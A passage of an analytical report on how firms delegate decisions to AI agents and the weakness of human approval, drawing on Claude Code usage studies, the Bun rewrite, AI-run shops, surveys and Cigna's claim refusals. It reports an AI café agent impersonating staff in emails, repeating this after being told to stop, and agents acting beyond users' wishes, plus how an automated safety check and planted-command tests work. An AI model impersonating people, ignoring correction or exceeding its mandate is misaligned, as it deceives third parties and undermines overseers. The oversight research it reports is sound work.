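Uber also can't put a useful cap on the harm. It could limit its software to 50 suspensions a day, but that wouldn't limit what each suspension does to a driver. Amazon's purchasing is closer to trading, because an order for white socks has a price and the worst outcome is usually unsold socks. An AI agent that answers customers' emails falls in between. The company can cap refunds, but one badly worded promise could cost far more than any refund.

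Liability is unusually clear in trading. ESMA holds an investment firm fully responsible for an algorithm even if the firm bought it from someone else, and Knight paid for its own error, though some other traders also got worse prices that morning and some got better ones. When Uber wrongly suspends a driver, the driver bears most of the loss, so the company has much less reason to build the equivalent of a position limit.

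Small loans have some of these advantages. The amounts are easy to cap, and a bank that keeps its loans bears the losses. A bank could let software lend up to £5 million to restaurants this month, with a hard block at that figure. But the bank would still have to decide whether to allow another £5 million next month, long before it knew how many of the first restaurants would repay.

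## How much do companies let AI agents decide now?

A trading firm sets limits for its software in advance, and regulators check that it does. But the employee who runs an AI agent often chooses how much it may do on its own, so a company's official policy can be a poor guide to what its agents decide. Records of how people use agents are better evidence, and the most detailed records in this report come from software development.

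### What programmers hand over

Anthropic sells Claude Code, an AI agent that reads, writes and runs code on a user's instructions. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions by 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. An AI classifier identified the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to the user or to Claude. It also sorted them into planning (what to do, which approach to take, what counts as finished) and execution (which files to change, what code to write, which commands to run). On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution ones.

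The typical session had about four rounds of instruction and response, and Claude took about ten actions per instruction, such as reading a file or running a command. It took 12 actions per instruction for users who seemed expert in the task, compared with about five for novices. This can be consistent with Aghion and Tirole's model, in which a better-informed boss keeps more control, because an expert can write instructions that leave less open. For example, an accountant who spells out the exact rules for reconciling two sets of books gives Claude more work while leaving it less to decide.

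An earlier Anthropic study, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), looked at how people supervise the same product, Claude Code. At the time, it asked for approval before each action by default. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users who had reached 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops.)

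So new users tend to approve the agent's actions in advance, while experienced users tend to let it work and step in when needed. Anthropic takes experienced users' extra interruptions as a sign that they are still watching, though it notes that they may also be attempting harder tasks. The figures cover only accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions when the study came out in February had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have trusted the agent from the start.

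Anthropic benefits from both findings, since they suggest that customers trust its product and remain in charge of it, and it used Claude to classify the sessions. The June study excludes sessions with no person taking part, which Anthropic describes as a substantial share of activity, so agents probably make a larger share of all decisions than these averages suggest.

The 70% may also overstate how much users control the plan. When Claude stopped work on its own, the most common reason, at 35%, was to offer the user a choice between approaches. A user who picks one has made a planning decision, but only among options Claude selected. The averages also weight every decision equally, so choosing a file name counts as much as choosing how to store customers' passwords.

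Anthropic examined nearly a million individual actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. A person seemed to be involved in 73% of them. The share was 87% for the simplest tasks and 67% for the most complex, probably because approving each step becomes impractical as the steps multiply. These figures are likely too high because Claude, which classified the actions, sometimes identified human involvement where there was none. However, it also couldn't detect whether anyone reviewed the work later.

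Only 0.8% of the actions, such as sending an email to a customer, seemed irreversible. But if they were spread evenly, about one in three jobs of 40 actions would include one.

Nearly half of the million actions were in software engineering, where supervision is unusually easy. A programmer can run the code, compare it with the previous version and review it before customers see it. Nobody can test a job offer or a legal settlement that way, and Anthropic thinks trust in agents may grow more slowly in law, medicine and finance. It also cites a survey of practitioners by Pan and colleagues (2025), who found that agents doing real work outside trials tended to be simple and supervised by people.

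Claude Code's users have since handed over more decisions. In August 2026, Anthropic changed the default setting so that users no longer have to approve every action, according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Users had been approving 97% of the requests. An AI classifier now checks each action and blocks those that look harmful. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), also published by Anthropic, reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default. Companies that never touched the setting gave up many small approvals because Anthropic changed the product, and their managers may never have discussed it.

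### A million lines in eleven days

Bun is a program for running and building JavaScript software. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wanted to move it from the programming language Zig to Rust, which prevents many of the memory errors that had been crashing it. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how he did this in 11 days in May, with up to 64 copies of Claude working at once. The rewrite added just over a million lines of code, and at the peak the agents wrote 1,300 lines a minute.

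Sumner could not have read all million lines in 11 days. Even at one line per second, that would take 280 hours, and 11 days contain only 264. Proper review is far slower. A careful engineer who reviewed 400 lines an hour at $100 an hour would need more than a year of 40-hour weeks to read Bun. Her review would cost about $250,000, compared with about $165,000 for the AI to write it.

He did keep the decisions that shaped the project. He chose the new language and decided to convert everything at once, staying as close as possible to the old code. He spent about three hours with Claude working out how to translate common patterns, read through the resulting guide, and tried it on three files before starting on the other 1,445. After that he mostly watched the output for problems, and when he found one, he changed the agents' instructions instead of fixing the code by hand. For example, when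 the agents wrote long comments to excuse clumsy workarounds, he told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it.

Those reviewers were also copies of Claude. Two of them checked each piece of code without seeing the reasoning of the copy that wrote it, and their only job was to find faults. Bun's existing tests, which make more than a million separate checks, then ran on the finished program. Sumner confirmed that the tests were really running, tried some commands himself and merged the code. The merge wasn't yet a release, but by July the new version was already running inside Claude Code on users' machines, as Willison (2026) found by inspecting his own copy.

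Sumner counts 19 faults that the rewrite introduced and the team later fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently, a difference a reader could also easily miss. Nineteen is a small number for a million lines, but it includes only the faults somebody has noticed. Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he had early access to the model.

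Few business decisions are this easy to supervise. The old program defined what the new one should do, and the tests could show whether it did. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, Sumner could learn with little effort how good the agents' proposal was, without understanding most of it. A bank considering a new lending policy can't run a million checks to see which borrowers will repay.

### Why surveys of firms disagree

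In August 2026 the technology news site VentureBeat asked readers and panel members about changes to "production", the live systems that a business depends on. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reports that 56% of those whose organisations deploy autonomous agents either let some changes go live on the strength of automated tests alone or were preparing to do so within a year. In July it had been 75%. The 56% combines what firms do with what they plan:

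| | All 140 respondents | Those whose organisations deploy agents |
|---|---|---|
| Already allow some low-risk changes without human review | 27% | 32% |
| Preparing to allow them within a year | 20% | 24% |
| Expect to keep human review | 35% | 42% |
| Don't deploy autonomous agents | 16% | – |

PYMNTS's *Companies Trust AI's Advice but Not Its Actions* (2026) gives a very different impression. In May, PYMNTS surveyed 60 senior technology executives at American companies with at least $1 billion in annual revenue. All the wholesalers, 90% of the retailers and 85% of the construction firms limited AI agents to looking things up. Only 5% of retailers let agents take actions, and only with human approval. The percentages are consistent with a sample of 20 firms per sector, which would make the 5% a single retailer.

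These surveys asked different people different questions. VentureBeat's respondents chose to answer a survey about agent reliability, and a firm counts towards the 32% if it exempts even one kind of low-risk change. PYMNTS asked large companies that deal in physical goods about their agents' access in general. A wholesaler that let an agent fix typos on its website might count towards VentureBeat's 32% and still tell PYMNTS that its agents can only look things up.

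The word "agent" probably affected the answers to the PYMNTS survey too. Zalando's software sets prices and Amazon's buys inventory, but a retail executive may think of such programs as pricing or inventory systems and leave them out when asked what AI agents are allowed to do. The retailers surveyed may therefore have handed over far more decisions than their answers suggest.

Counting firms also gives a different result from counting actions. If nine companies each let an agent do ten supervised look-ups a day, and one other company lets its agents make 1,000 unsupervised changes a day, only 10% of the companies allow unsupervised action, but about 92% of the actions are unsupervised. Anthropic's figures resemble a count of actions, because heavy users contribute most of them.

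The drop from 75% to 56% in a month is harder to explain. VentureBeat surveyed a new, self-selected group each time. Having more people with the final say over buying AI in the August group doesn't explain the drop, because the share fell from 88% to 61% among those buyers alone. But about 118 of the August respondents worked at organisations that deploy agents, so even a random sample would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points. Few companies could rebuild their release process in a month, so the drop is more likely to reflect changed plans, or different people answering, than firms taking back authority their agents already had.

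Of the respondents whose organisations test AI before deploying it, 61% said that in the past year an agent or AI feature had passed its tests and then caused a failure that customers saw. Plumb also reports that 30% expected reliability spending to grow most in human review, while 26% expected it to grow most in monitoring of live systems.

### Klarna keeps the chatbot and hires people

Customer service is a harder test for AI agents than code because an agent that answers customers can immediately cause trouble outside the company. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, said in February 2024 that an AI assistant had handled 2.3 million chats in its first month, about two thirds of the total (Customer Experience Dive). The assistant did the work of 700 full-time staff, and Klarna expected it to improve the year's profit by $40 million (EMARKETER's *Klarna backtracks AI customer service plans*).

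These figures measure how many conversations the assistant handled, not how much it could decide. An assistant can tell a customer when a payment is due without having the authority to grant a refund or an extra month to pay. A company could automate two thirds of its chats and still leave every refund to its staff or to a fixed rule.

In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" and that this had lowered quality (Fortune, 2025). Klarna started recruiting people who could log in and work remotely, in what he called an "Uber-type" arrangement. He wanted customers to know they could always reach a human, according to PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service*.

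Klarna took little work away from its chatbot, though EMARKETER called this a sharp reversal. The company hoped the recruits would replace a few thousand outsourced workers, and the chatbot still handled two thirds of inquiries. A spokesperson told Fortune that Klarna was "very much still AI-first" and still wasn't replacing most employees who left. By early 2026 Klarna said the chatbot did the work of more than 850 full-time staff, according to Sacra's *Klarna Monetizes Premium Human Support*. The main change for customers was a firmer promise that they could reach a person.

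Siemiatkowski's explanation fits the theory fairly well. A company sees the saving from each automated chat immediately, but it may take months to notice customers who gave up and went elsewhere. General Electric's head office similarly left alone the businesses whose results it could measure. A firm that does this but measures the wrong thing will leave alone businesses it should supervise.

Siemiatkowski's complaint about quality is hard to reconcile with one of Klarna's own figures, though. Customer Experience Dive reports that repeat issues had fallen by 25% since the chatbot's launch, and customers usually come back when the first answer was poor. Perhaps the chatbot handled simple questions well but complicated ones badly. That would explain why he later described a split in which AI takes the easy questions and people provide "VIP" service.

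Klarna could adjust quickly because thousands of outsourced people were still answering its customers. A company that had let all of its customer service workers go would have had to recruit and train replacements while complaints came in.

### Shops run by AI agents

Andon Labs, a startup in San Francisco, gives agents far more authority than most businesses would. It took a three-year lease on a shop in the city and put an agent called Luna in charge, with $100,000, a company card and internet access. Luna's job was to start and run a profitable retail business there. Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, reports that Luna, which runs on one of Anthropic's Claude models, designed the brand, chose the stock, set prices and opening hours, and hired the staff.

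Andon Labs gave Mona, an AI agent that runs on Google's Gemini, about $21,000 for a café in Stockholm. According to Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona*, the agent handles nearly everything except making and serving the coffee. It set up the electricity and internet, secured a permit for outdoor seating and opened accounts with wholesalers.

Mona was worse at the daily routine. Some days it ordered too much bread, and on others it ordered too late and the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. It also bought 6,000 napkins and 3,000 rubber gloves. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs blamed the model's limited memory, since Mona forgot orders once they dropped out of the text it could take in at one time (Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*). Limited memory doesn't explain all of Mona's mistakes. According to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café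 and Business Boomed*, Mona also bought 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove and then suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven, where staff said they would probably explode.

By May the café had taken in about $5,700 and had less than $5,000 of its budget left, though much of the spending was on one-time setup costs. It was still losing money in November. On most days it made fewer than ten sales, and on many of those days Mona's AI costs matched or exceeded its revenue (Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit*). Luna's shop hadn't made a profit by August either. An SFGate reporter found no customers there in September, judging by the headline of Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

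Many shops run by people also fail, so the losses alone don't show that an agent can't manage one. Mona's emails are a clearer warning. It wrote to the alcohol licensing department under an employee's name, reasoning that officials would reply faster to a human. After staff told it to stop, it did the same under another colleague's name.

In *Why autonomous AI demands a new model of organizational authority*, Duet attributes the failures partly to unclear limits on what the agents were allowed to do. She recommends a written record for each agent of what it may do, in what circumstances and under whose supervision. This is a mandate in the sense used for trading software, and a spending limit would have caught the napkin order. But Mona had already been told not to impersonate people when it did so the second time, and a written rule is no stronger than a spoken one unless something enforces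 it. Andon Labs could have held every email to a public authority until a person approved it, much as a trading firm's hard block stops an order that is too large.

People at Andon Labs still made some of the most serious decisions, although co-founder Lukas Petersson describes its businesses as having no human "decision-makers", according to Fortune (2026). The lab itself employs the shop's workers, with guaranteed pay, so that nobody's livelihood depends only on an AI's judgement. The lab also played a large part in the firing that put Luna in the headlines. The worker had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier but lost track of it, and had given only warnings and extra training. The lab told Luna to look up its own rules and consider whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna then recommended dismissal, which people at the lab reviewed and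 carried out.

Luna proposed firing the worker, but people decided when to raise the question and could refuse. Stan quotes Petersson as saying that a human boss would probably have fired the worker much sooner. At Amazon's warehouse in Baltimore, software started the dismissal process, and a supervisor could step in to stop it. Amazon's system was far simpler than Luna but had more control over who faced dismissal.

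Newer models have had a shorter trial. In late November 2026, Andon Labs let Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon start five online businesses each, with $1,000 per business, a bank account and no human help. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that all 15 had lost money after 77 hours. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* lists the results. One business, a same-day printing service for funeral programmes, made two sales and lost $503. GPT-6.2 Astra came first with an average loss of $89 and no sales. Three days is too short to judge a business, and ranking by profit over that period rewards an agent for doing very little.

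Andon Labs gives its agents wide authority over these businesses to find out what goes wrong, so it can tolerate losses that would lead an ordinary owner to take ordering away from the agent or close the shop. The results so far would give a profit-seeking retailer little reason to copy it.

### Which decisions have moved

The engineers Vorwerck interviewed let Claude Code do a great deal alone, and what they hold back is similar across companies. Kai Zhou of Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, uses the automatic checks for all his own code. One agent worked from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. and left him three proposed changes. But when Claude reviews a colleague's code for him, he reads each review before it goes out. Evan Magnussen of Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, has set Claude not to send emails or Slack messages without his approval. Chad Kunsman of Gusto, which makes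 software for small businesses, said, "Ultimately, you're still responsible for what happens," and he checks every step himself when the agent is working on live infrastructure.

Anthropic picked these customers to promote the product, so they probably trust it more than most companies do, yet even they keep these actions for themselves. Whether an action can be undone explains the pattern better than the difficulty of the task, since a night of research is much harder than a Slack message. Zhou can throw away three bad proposals in the morning and lose only the computing bill, but Magnussen can't take back a message once a customer has read it.

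The decisions firms have handed to AI agents are therefore mostly about how to carry out a task that a person has chosen, where the firm can check or undo the result before it reaches anyone else. Agents also answer routine customer questions, with a person available when the answer isn't good enough. People still mostly choose the goal and decide when a large project is ready to merge. They also keep control of dismissals, even at Andon Labs, and of many of the messages sent in their names. Firms have given older software more authority in some of these areas, as Uber's drivers found, so their caution applies more to a new and less predictable kind of system than to automation in general.

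The goods companies in the PYMNTS survey set a similar limit. Three quarters of the wholesalers use AI to write contracts and proposals, but none of them lets an agent do more than look things up. A wholesaler can correct a draft contract at almost no cost, but it may have to honour one that an agent has already sent.

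## Does a person who approves still decide?

Evan Magnussen approves each Slack message before Claude sends it, and people at Andon Labs reviewed Luna's advice before they dismissed a worker. They each had a single message or case to consider, but most approvals come in long series. A firm that relies on them needs to know whether the reviewer would stop a bad proposal. As with overrides, the approval rate alone can't show this. A better test is to insert a plainly wrong proposal and count how many people reject it.

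### A planted command

Anthropic ran a test of this kind before it made an automated check the default in Claude Code. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers knew they were taking part in an evaluation, but not which behaviour it would measure. Partway through each session, one of Claude's permission requests showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text on the screen changed, so the dangerous command could not run.

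The testers refused the command in 143 sessions, or 13.6%. The automated check, itself an AI model, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

Human approval would have added very little to the check. The testers refused only six commands that the check let through, so a firm that required both approvals would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for the check alone. The testers refused 15% of the commands that the check caught but only 5% of the 116 that it missed. Presumably, commands that a model wrongly classifies as harmless often look harmless to programmers too.

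People refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the check's refusal rate stayed flat.

The testers worked in an environment built for the study and had nothing of their own at stake. A programmer about to lose her own database might read more carefully. But people usually take more care when they know they are being evaluated. Anthropic also has an interest in the result, since it built the check and sells a product that gets more use when nobody has to interrupt it. Still, the gap is very large. Even if real users were three times as vigilant as the testers, they would catch only about 41%.

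The software did worse in an earlier test. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes running a version of the check on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee wanted. It missed 17% of them, or about nine. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. In one case, the user had asked Claude to clean up a proposed code change, and the check treated this as permission to overwrite the project's history. Users know better than the software what they meant. Anthropic concedes that the check is arguably a step backwards for someone who reads every request carefully.

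Few users seem to have done that. By June 2026, nearly half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules exempting some commands from approval, and most of these rules were broad enough to let Claude run almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission requests switched off. Without an automated check, these users would probably have had none.

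Anthropic also used a model to grade real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose the mode themselves and may have picked different ones for different jobs.

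The check became the default for new sessions on individual and team plans from 14 August. Large companies on the Enterprise plan still had to opt in, so that their administrators could review the change first. In October Anthropic said it would extend the default to most of its Claude apps. If the check blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

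### What was the doctor's signature for?

Anthropic could stop asking programmers for approval because no law required it to ask. But many American states require a doctor to make the decision when a health insurer refuses to pay on medical grounds.

In March 2023 ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, and The Capitol Forum described how Cigna, one of the largest American insurers, handled this requirement for some cheap tests and procedures. Cigna listed the conditions for which it would cover each one. Software compared claims with the list, and Cigna's doctors signed the refusals in batches. Cigna calls the system PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". According to company documents, its doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One doctor refused 121,000. A former Cigna doctor said that signing 50 refusals took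 ten seconds.

At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 refusals take 100 hours, but at five minutes each they would take 25,000 hours, which is full-time work for more than 70 doctors over the two months.

Cigna's own estimates suggest it didn't hire them because proper reviews would have cost more than the refusals saved. In 2014 it considered adding a nerve test to the list. It expected to refuse more than 17,800 claims a year that it had been paying, and to save roughly $2.4 million, or about $135 per refusal. But former executives told ProPublica that an ordinary refusal, in which a nurse screens the claim and a doctor reviews it, could cost a few hundred dollars. At $200 each, proper reviews would have cost about $3.6 million, more than paying for the tests. The refusals saved money only because a doctor spent 1.2 seconds on each, which costs five cents at $150 an hour.

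One of the refused claims was for a $350 vitamin D test that Nick van Terheyden's doctor had ordered for his bone pain. Van Terheyden, a physician, appealed. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency, though he could hardly have documented one without a test. Seven months after the test, an independent doctor read his medical record and found that the test had been necessary, and Cigna paid. Cigna had estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx refusal, so it would seldom have learned of mistakes like this one.

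Cigna says the story was full of errors. By its account, PxDx covers about 50 low-cost procedures and automatically pays 94% of the claims it reviews. Cigna says the review happens after treatment, so nobody goes without care, and most patients owe nothing extra after a refusal. It also says that the savings go to employers and other clients, and that its doctors have no incentive to refuse claims. The Becker's article *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report ‘riddled with factual errors’* adds that a doctor individually reviews each mismatched claim and receives no more than 50 at a time. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), which lawyers for both sides filed in a lawsuit over PxDx, Cigna calls the figure of 1.2 seconds inaccurate and says its doctors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before signing.

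Even on Cigna's account, the doctor seems to have had little to add. The software had already compared the codes with the policy. A doctor who checked them again could confirm that they didn't match, but couldn't find out why van Terheyden's physician had suspected a deficiency. Uber's fraud reviewers, whose work the Amsterdam court called symbolic, were in much the same position.

PxDx applied a fixed list, which left almost nothing for the software to decide. That matters more than whether it is an "algorithm", which Cigna (2025) denies in court. The people who wrote the list made the decision in advance. That could be a sensible way to handle cheap tests, but in many states doctors are legally expected to consider the particular patient, and according to ProPublica nobody did. Because a doctor signed, Cigna could apply a general rule and present each result as a doctor's decision.

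Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023, alleging that its insurance plans promised that a medical director would decide whether care was medically necessary. Cigna replied that its medical directors did decide, since they signed the refusals. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected that reading in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2025). The judge held that the plan's wording can't allow an algorithm to decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". The judge added that, under the patients' allegations, doctors spend 1.2 seconds on a claim and can't even oversee the algorithm.

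At this stage, a judge must assume that the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true, so the ruling doesn't establish what Cigna's doctors did. The court also dismissed the claim for unpaid benefits. It found that three of the six plaintiffs couldn't sue over PxDx because they hadn't rebutted Cigna's evidence that it hadn't used the system on their claims.

In August 2026 the case was still more than a year from trial, which the court had set for 30 November 2027. Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to the two sides' *Joint Stipulation* (2026), and lawyers were questioning witnesses jointly for this case and a similar one in Connecticut. The parties proposed that the plaintiffs apply for class-action status on 29 October 2026 and that argument over it run until March 2027.

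### Experiments on people who review machines

Fabrizio Dell'Acqua studied this kind of inattention before companies had AI agents to supervise. For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), he hired 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 CVs each. He gave some of them recommendations from an AI whose quality he varied at random. Recruiters with the better AI spent less time on the CVs, were more likely to accept the recommendation without question, and judged the applicants less accurately than recruiters with the worse AI.

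The model of checking effort predicts that people will check good software less. Checking less may even make sense for the recruiter, who saves time, but the employer gets worse hires.

*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but about 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone. The losses were concentrated in tasks where people made decisions, and results were more promising in tasks where they created something. The combination tended to do best where people outperformed the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone where the AI outperformed them.

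Those experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, and AI has since become better than people at many more tasks. If the pattern still holds, human approval now worsens more decisions than it did then.

Some newer results differ, though. The merchants at the spare-parts chain raised profits by correcting the software's forecasts, because they had information about the products that the software lacked. Anthropic's testers were looking at someone else's project and had no such knowledge. A reviewer's private information may therefore matter more than whether people or machines are better at the task on average.

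### Why reviewers miss mistakes

People miss a larger share of mistakes when mistakes are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner showed this in 2005 by asking people to search images of packed bags for tools. When half the images contained a tool, people missed 7% of the tools. When 1% did, they missed 30%. They had no other work to distract them, but they had learned to expect nothing and gave up sooner. The total number missed can still fall as mistakes become rarer. In 1,000 bags, missing 7% of 500 tools leaves 35 undetected, while missing 30% of ten leaves three. But a firm gets less from its reviewer as its AI improves, even if she tries just as hard.

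Reviewers with too many items to check can miss mistakes they would have found with more time. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, measures the load on reviewers as the number of items multiplied by the time each one needs. If that load grows by a constant percentage and the number of reviewers grows by a constant amount, the load eventually exceeds what they can handle. When the load grows at 30% a year, doubling the number of reviewers delays this by only 2.6 years. Naito also cites evidence from patent offices, where examiners with less time per application searched less and granted more patents, and the patents they granted were less often valid.

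That argument concerns institutions such as courts and patent offices, which can't easily control how much people send them. But a company chooses how many AI agents to run. If its reviewers can't keep up, that is partly because its managers decided the extra output was worth more than the review.

People can defer to an AI even when they have time to review its suggestion and are looking at the right thing. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assess mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The least experienced radiologists were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 20% of the time when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figure fell from 82% to 46%. Experience reduced the deference, but even the most experienced radiologists' judgement was far from independent.

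Language models may strengthen this effect because they supply reasons along with their answers. Relins and Birks (2026), writing about policing in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, argue without measuring it that the models' fluent justifications only look like explanations. Anthropic designed its automated check with a similar risk in mind. It removes Claude's own explanations from what the check reads so that they can't lead the check to a bad decision. A human reviewer usually reads those explanations and may have little other information.

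Reviewers may also lose the skill they need. *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel. In examinations done without the AI, doctors found at least one growth of a type that can become cancerous in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced it and in 22.4% afterwards. Because this was a before-and-after comparison, something else, such as a heavier workload, may explain part of the fall. But if the doctors did lose skill, giving them more time wouldn't fully restore it.

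Finally, a reviewer who finds the mistakes may get into trouble for the time it takes. Cigna sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard showing how many PxDx cases they had cleared. *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her* (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024) reports the account of Debby Day, who worked there for nearly 15 years. She reviewed a different kind of case, which nurses had marked for refusal or were unsure about. Day says the nurses' files increasingly contained errors. In one case, a newborn needed an epilepsy evaluation, but the nurse had listed the mother as the patient. Day corrected the error, which would otherwise almost certainly have led to a refusal.

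Day cleared fewer cases than many of her colleagues. She says her bosses warned her in late 2020 to work faster or risk losing her job, and that some colleagues kept pace by refusing cases quickly. By her account, she had the skill and the information to decide, and Cigna penalised her for using them. When reviewers are judged by the number of cases they clear, the time Day spent on the newborn's file counts against her, and she gets no credit for the mistake she prevented.

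### The moral crumple zone

A signature also shows whom to blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compared people who work with automated systems to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone is a person who takes the blame for a system's failure without having had real control over it, so the system and the company behind it are blamed less.

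One of Elish's cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Its autopilot disconnected when ice blocked the speed sensors, and the pilots suddenly had to take over in confusing conditions. They made serious mistakes, but the automation had left them with little practice flying by hand at high altitude.

Cigna's doctors only partly fit the description. The refusal letters carried their signatures, and ProPublica published some of their names alongside the number of claims each had refused. The people who maintained the list didn't have to sign anything. But the patients sued Cigna, not its doctors, and the judge counted the thin review against the company. A signature can protect a firm from blame only if outsiders accept that the signer made the decision.

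Programmers who approve commands are more exposed to blame. If a programmer approves 200 commands in a day and misreads one, the log may show them by name as having approved the deletion of a customer's data. Reading all 200 properly, at 30 seconds each, would have taken an hour and 40 minutes. The employer may never have allowed for that time, and the log won't record whether it did.

### What people still refuse

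The users who approved 97% of Claude's permission requests still exercised some judgement. Anthropic found that users of the same product rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, 13 times the rejection rate for permission requests.

The timing probably explains some of the difference. A user sees a plan before the work begins, when changing direction is still easy. A permission request arrives in the middle of the job, often while she is thinking about something else, and every refusal delays the work. A plan is also about what she wants, which she knows better than Claude does, while a command may involve technical details that she delegated so that she wouldn't have to think about them. And a bad plan can waste a whole night's work, so it makes sense to check it more carefully.

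A user may also reject a plan because she has changed her mind or wants a different design. Her rejection shows that she is deciding, but not that she would notice something dangerous. Anthropic planted its dangerous commands in permission requests, so its study didn't measure how many people would have caught the same danger in a plan.

Reviewers at insurers can catch mistakes as well. Doctors had signed and upheld van Terheyden's refusal, but a doctor who didn't work for Cigna and had the medical record to read reversed it. Day caught the mistake about the newborn because she took the time to read the file. Firms could redesign their reviews to ask people fewer questions and choose ones they can answer.

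Approving a plan still leaves the agent to decide whatever the plan doesn't mention. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user asked Claude to "clean up old branches" (outdated versions of a project's code). Claude drew up a list by matching names and tried to delete the copies on the shared server, although the user may have meant only the ones on their own machine. A careful person could have approved a plan to "clean up old branches" without realising that it left Claude to choose what to delete.

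## How do liability, regulation and insurance change the incentive?

A firm can usually improve human review by paying for more of its reviewers' time, but it has little reason to if other people bear most of the cost of the mistakes, as drivers do when Uber wrongly suspends them. Suppose a letting company uses software to accept or reject prospective tenants. The software is wrong about 0.5% of applicants, a human review costs $2, and the reviewer catches 80% of the errors. When the software wrongly rejects a family, the company loses $300 because the flat stays empty longer, and the family loses $2,700 on hotels, storage and new applications.

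Each review saves the company 0.5% × 80% × $300, or $1.20, so the company won't pay $2 for it. But the review saves the company and the family a combined $12, six times its cost. Preventing one error takes 250 reviews, which cost $500.

The law can make the company pay part of the family's loss. Part can be enough, because review saves the company money once the average error costs it more than $500. If one in ten wrongly rejected families sued and recovered their $2,700, the average error would cost the company $570, and it would pay for review. The company wouldn't pay for review if only one in 20 did, because the average error would then cost it $435.

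This assumes a good reviewer. If she caught only 13.6% of errors, the rate at which Anthropic's testers refused the planted command, preventing one error would cost about $2,900. Review would then barely be worthwhile, even for a company that bore the full $3,000 cost of an error.

The company might also cut its legal costs more cheaply by paying an employee five cents to click "approve" without reading anything. The click catches no errors, but suppose half of the families who would have sued give up because a human approved the decision. The average error then costs the company $435 instead of $570, which saves it about 68 cents per application. The click also makes proper review unprofitable again. Giving legal credit for a click can therefore lead to worse decisions than giving no credit for human involvement.

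### Who answers for what the software does?

Jake Moffatt was booking a flight to his grandmother's funeral when Air Canada's chatbot told him he could claim a cheaper bereavement fare afterwards. The airline's policy didn't allow this. He took the airline to a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia, where Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot had told him. The tribunal took this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions (quoted in Low, 2024, *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*). It called that "a remarkable submission" and treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website.

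*Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man* (Thompson, 2024) reports that the tribunal found Air Canada owed its chatbot's users a duty of care and hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The claimant, Moffatt, won C$650.88 in damages. The decision doesn't bind other courts, and the sum gives an airline little reason to check its chatbot. If the chatbot misled 100 people in the same way and only Moffatt claimed, the damages would average about C$6.50 per error.

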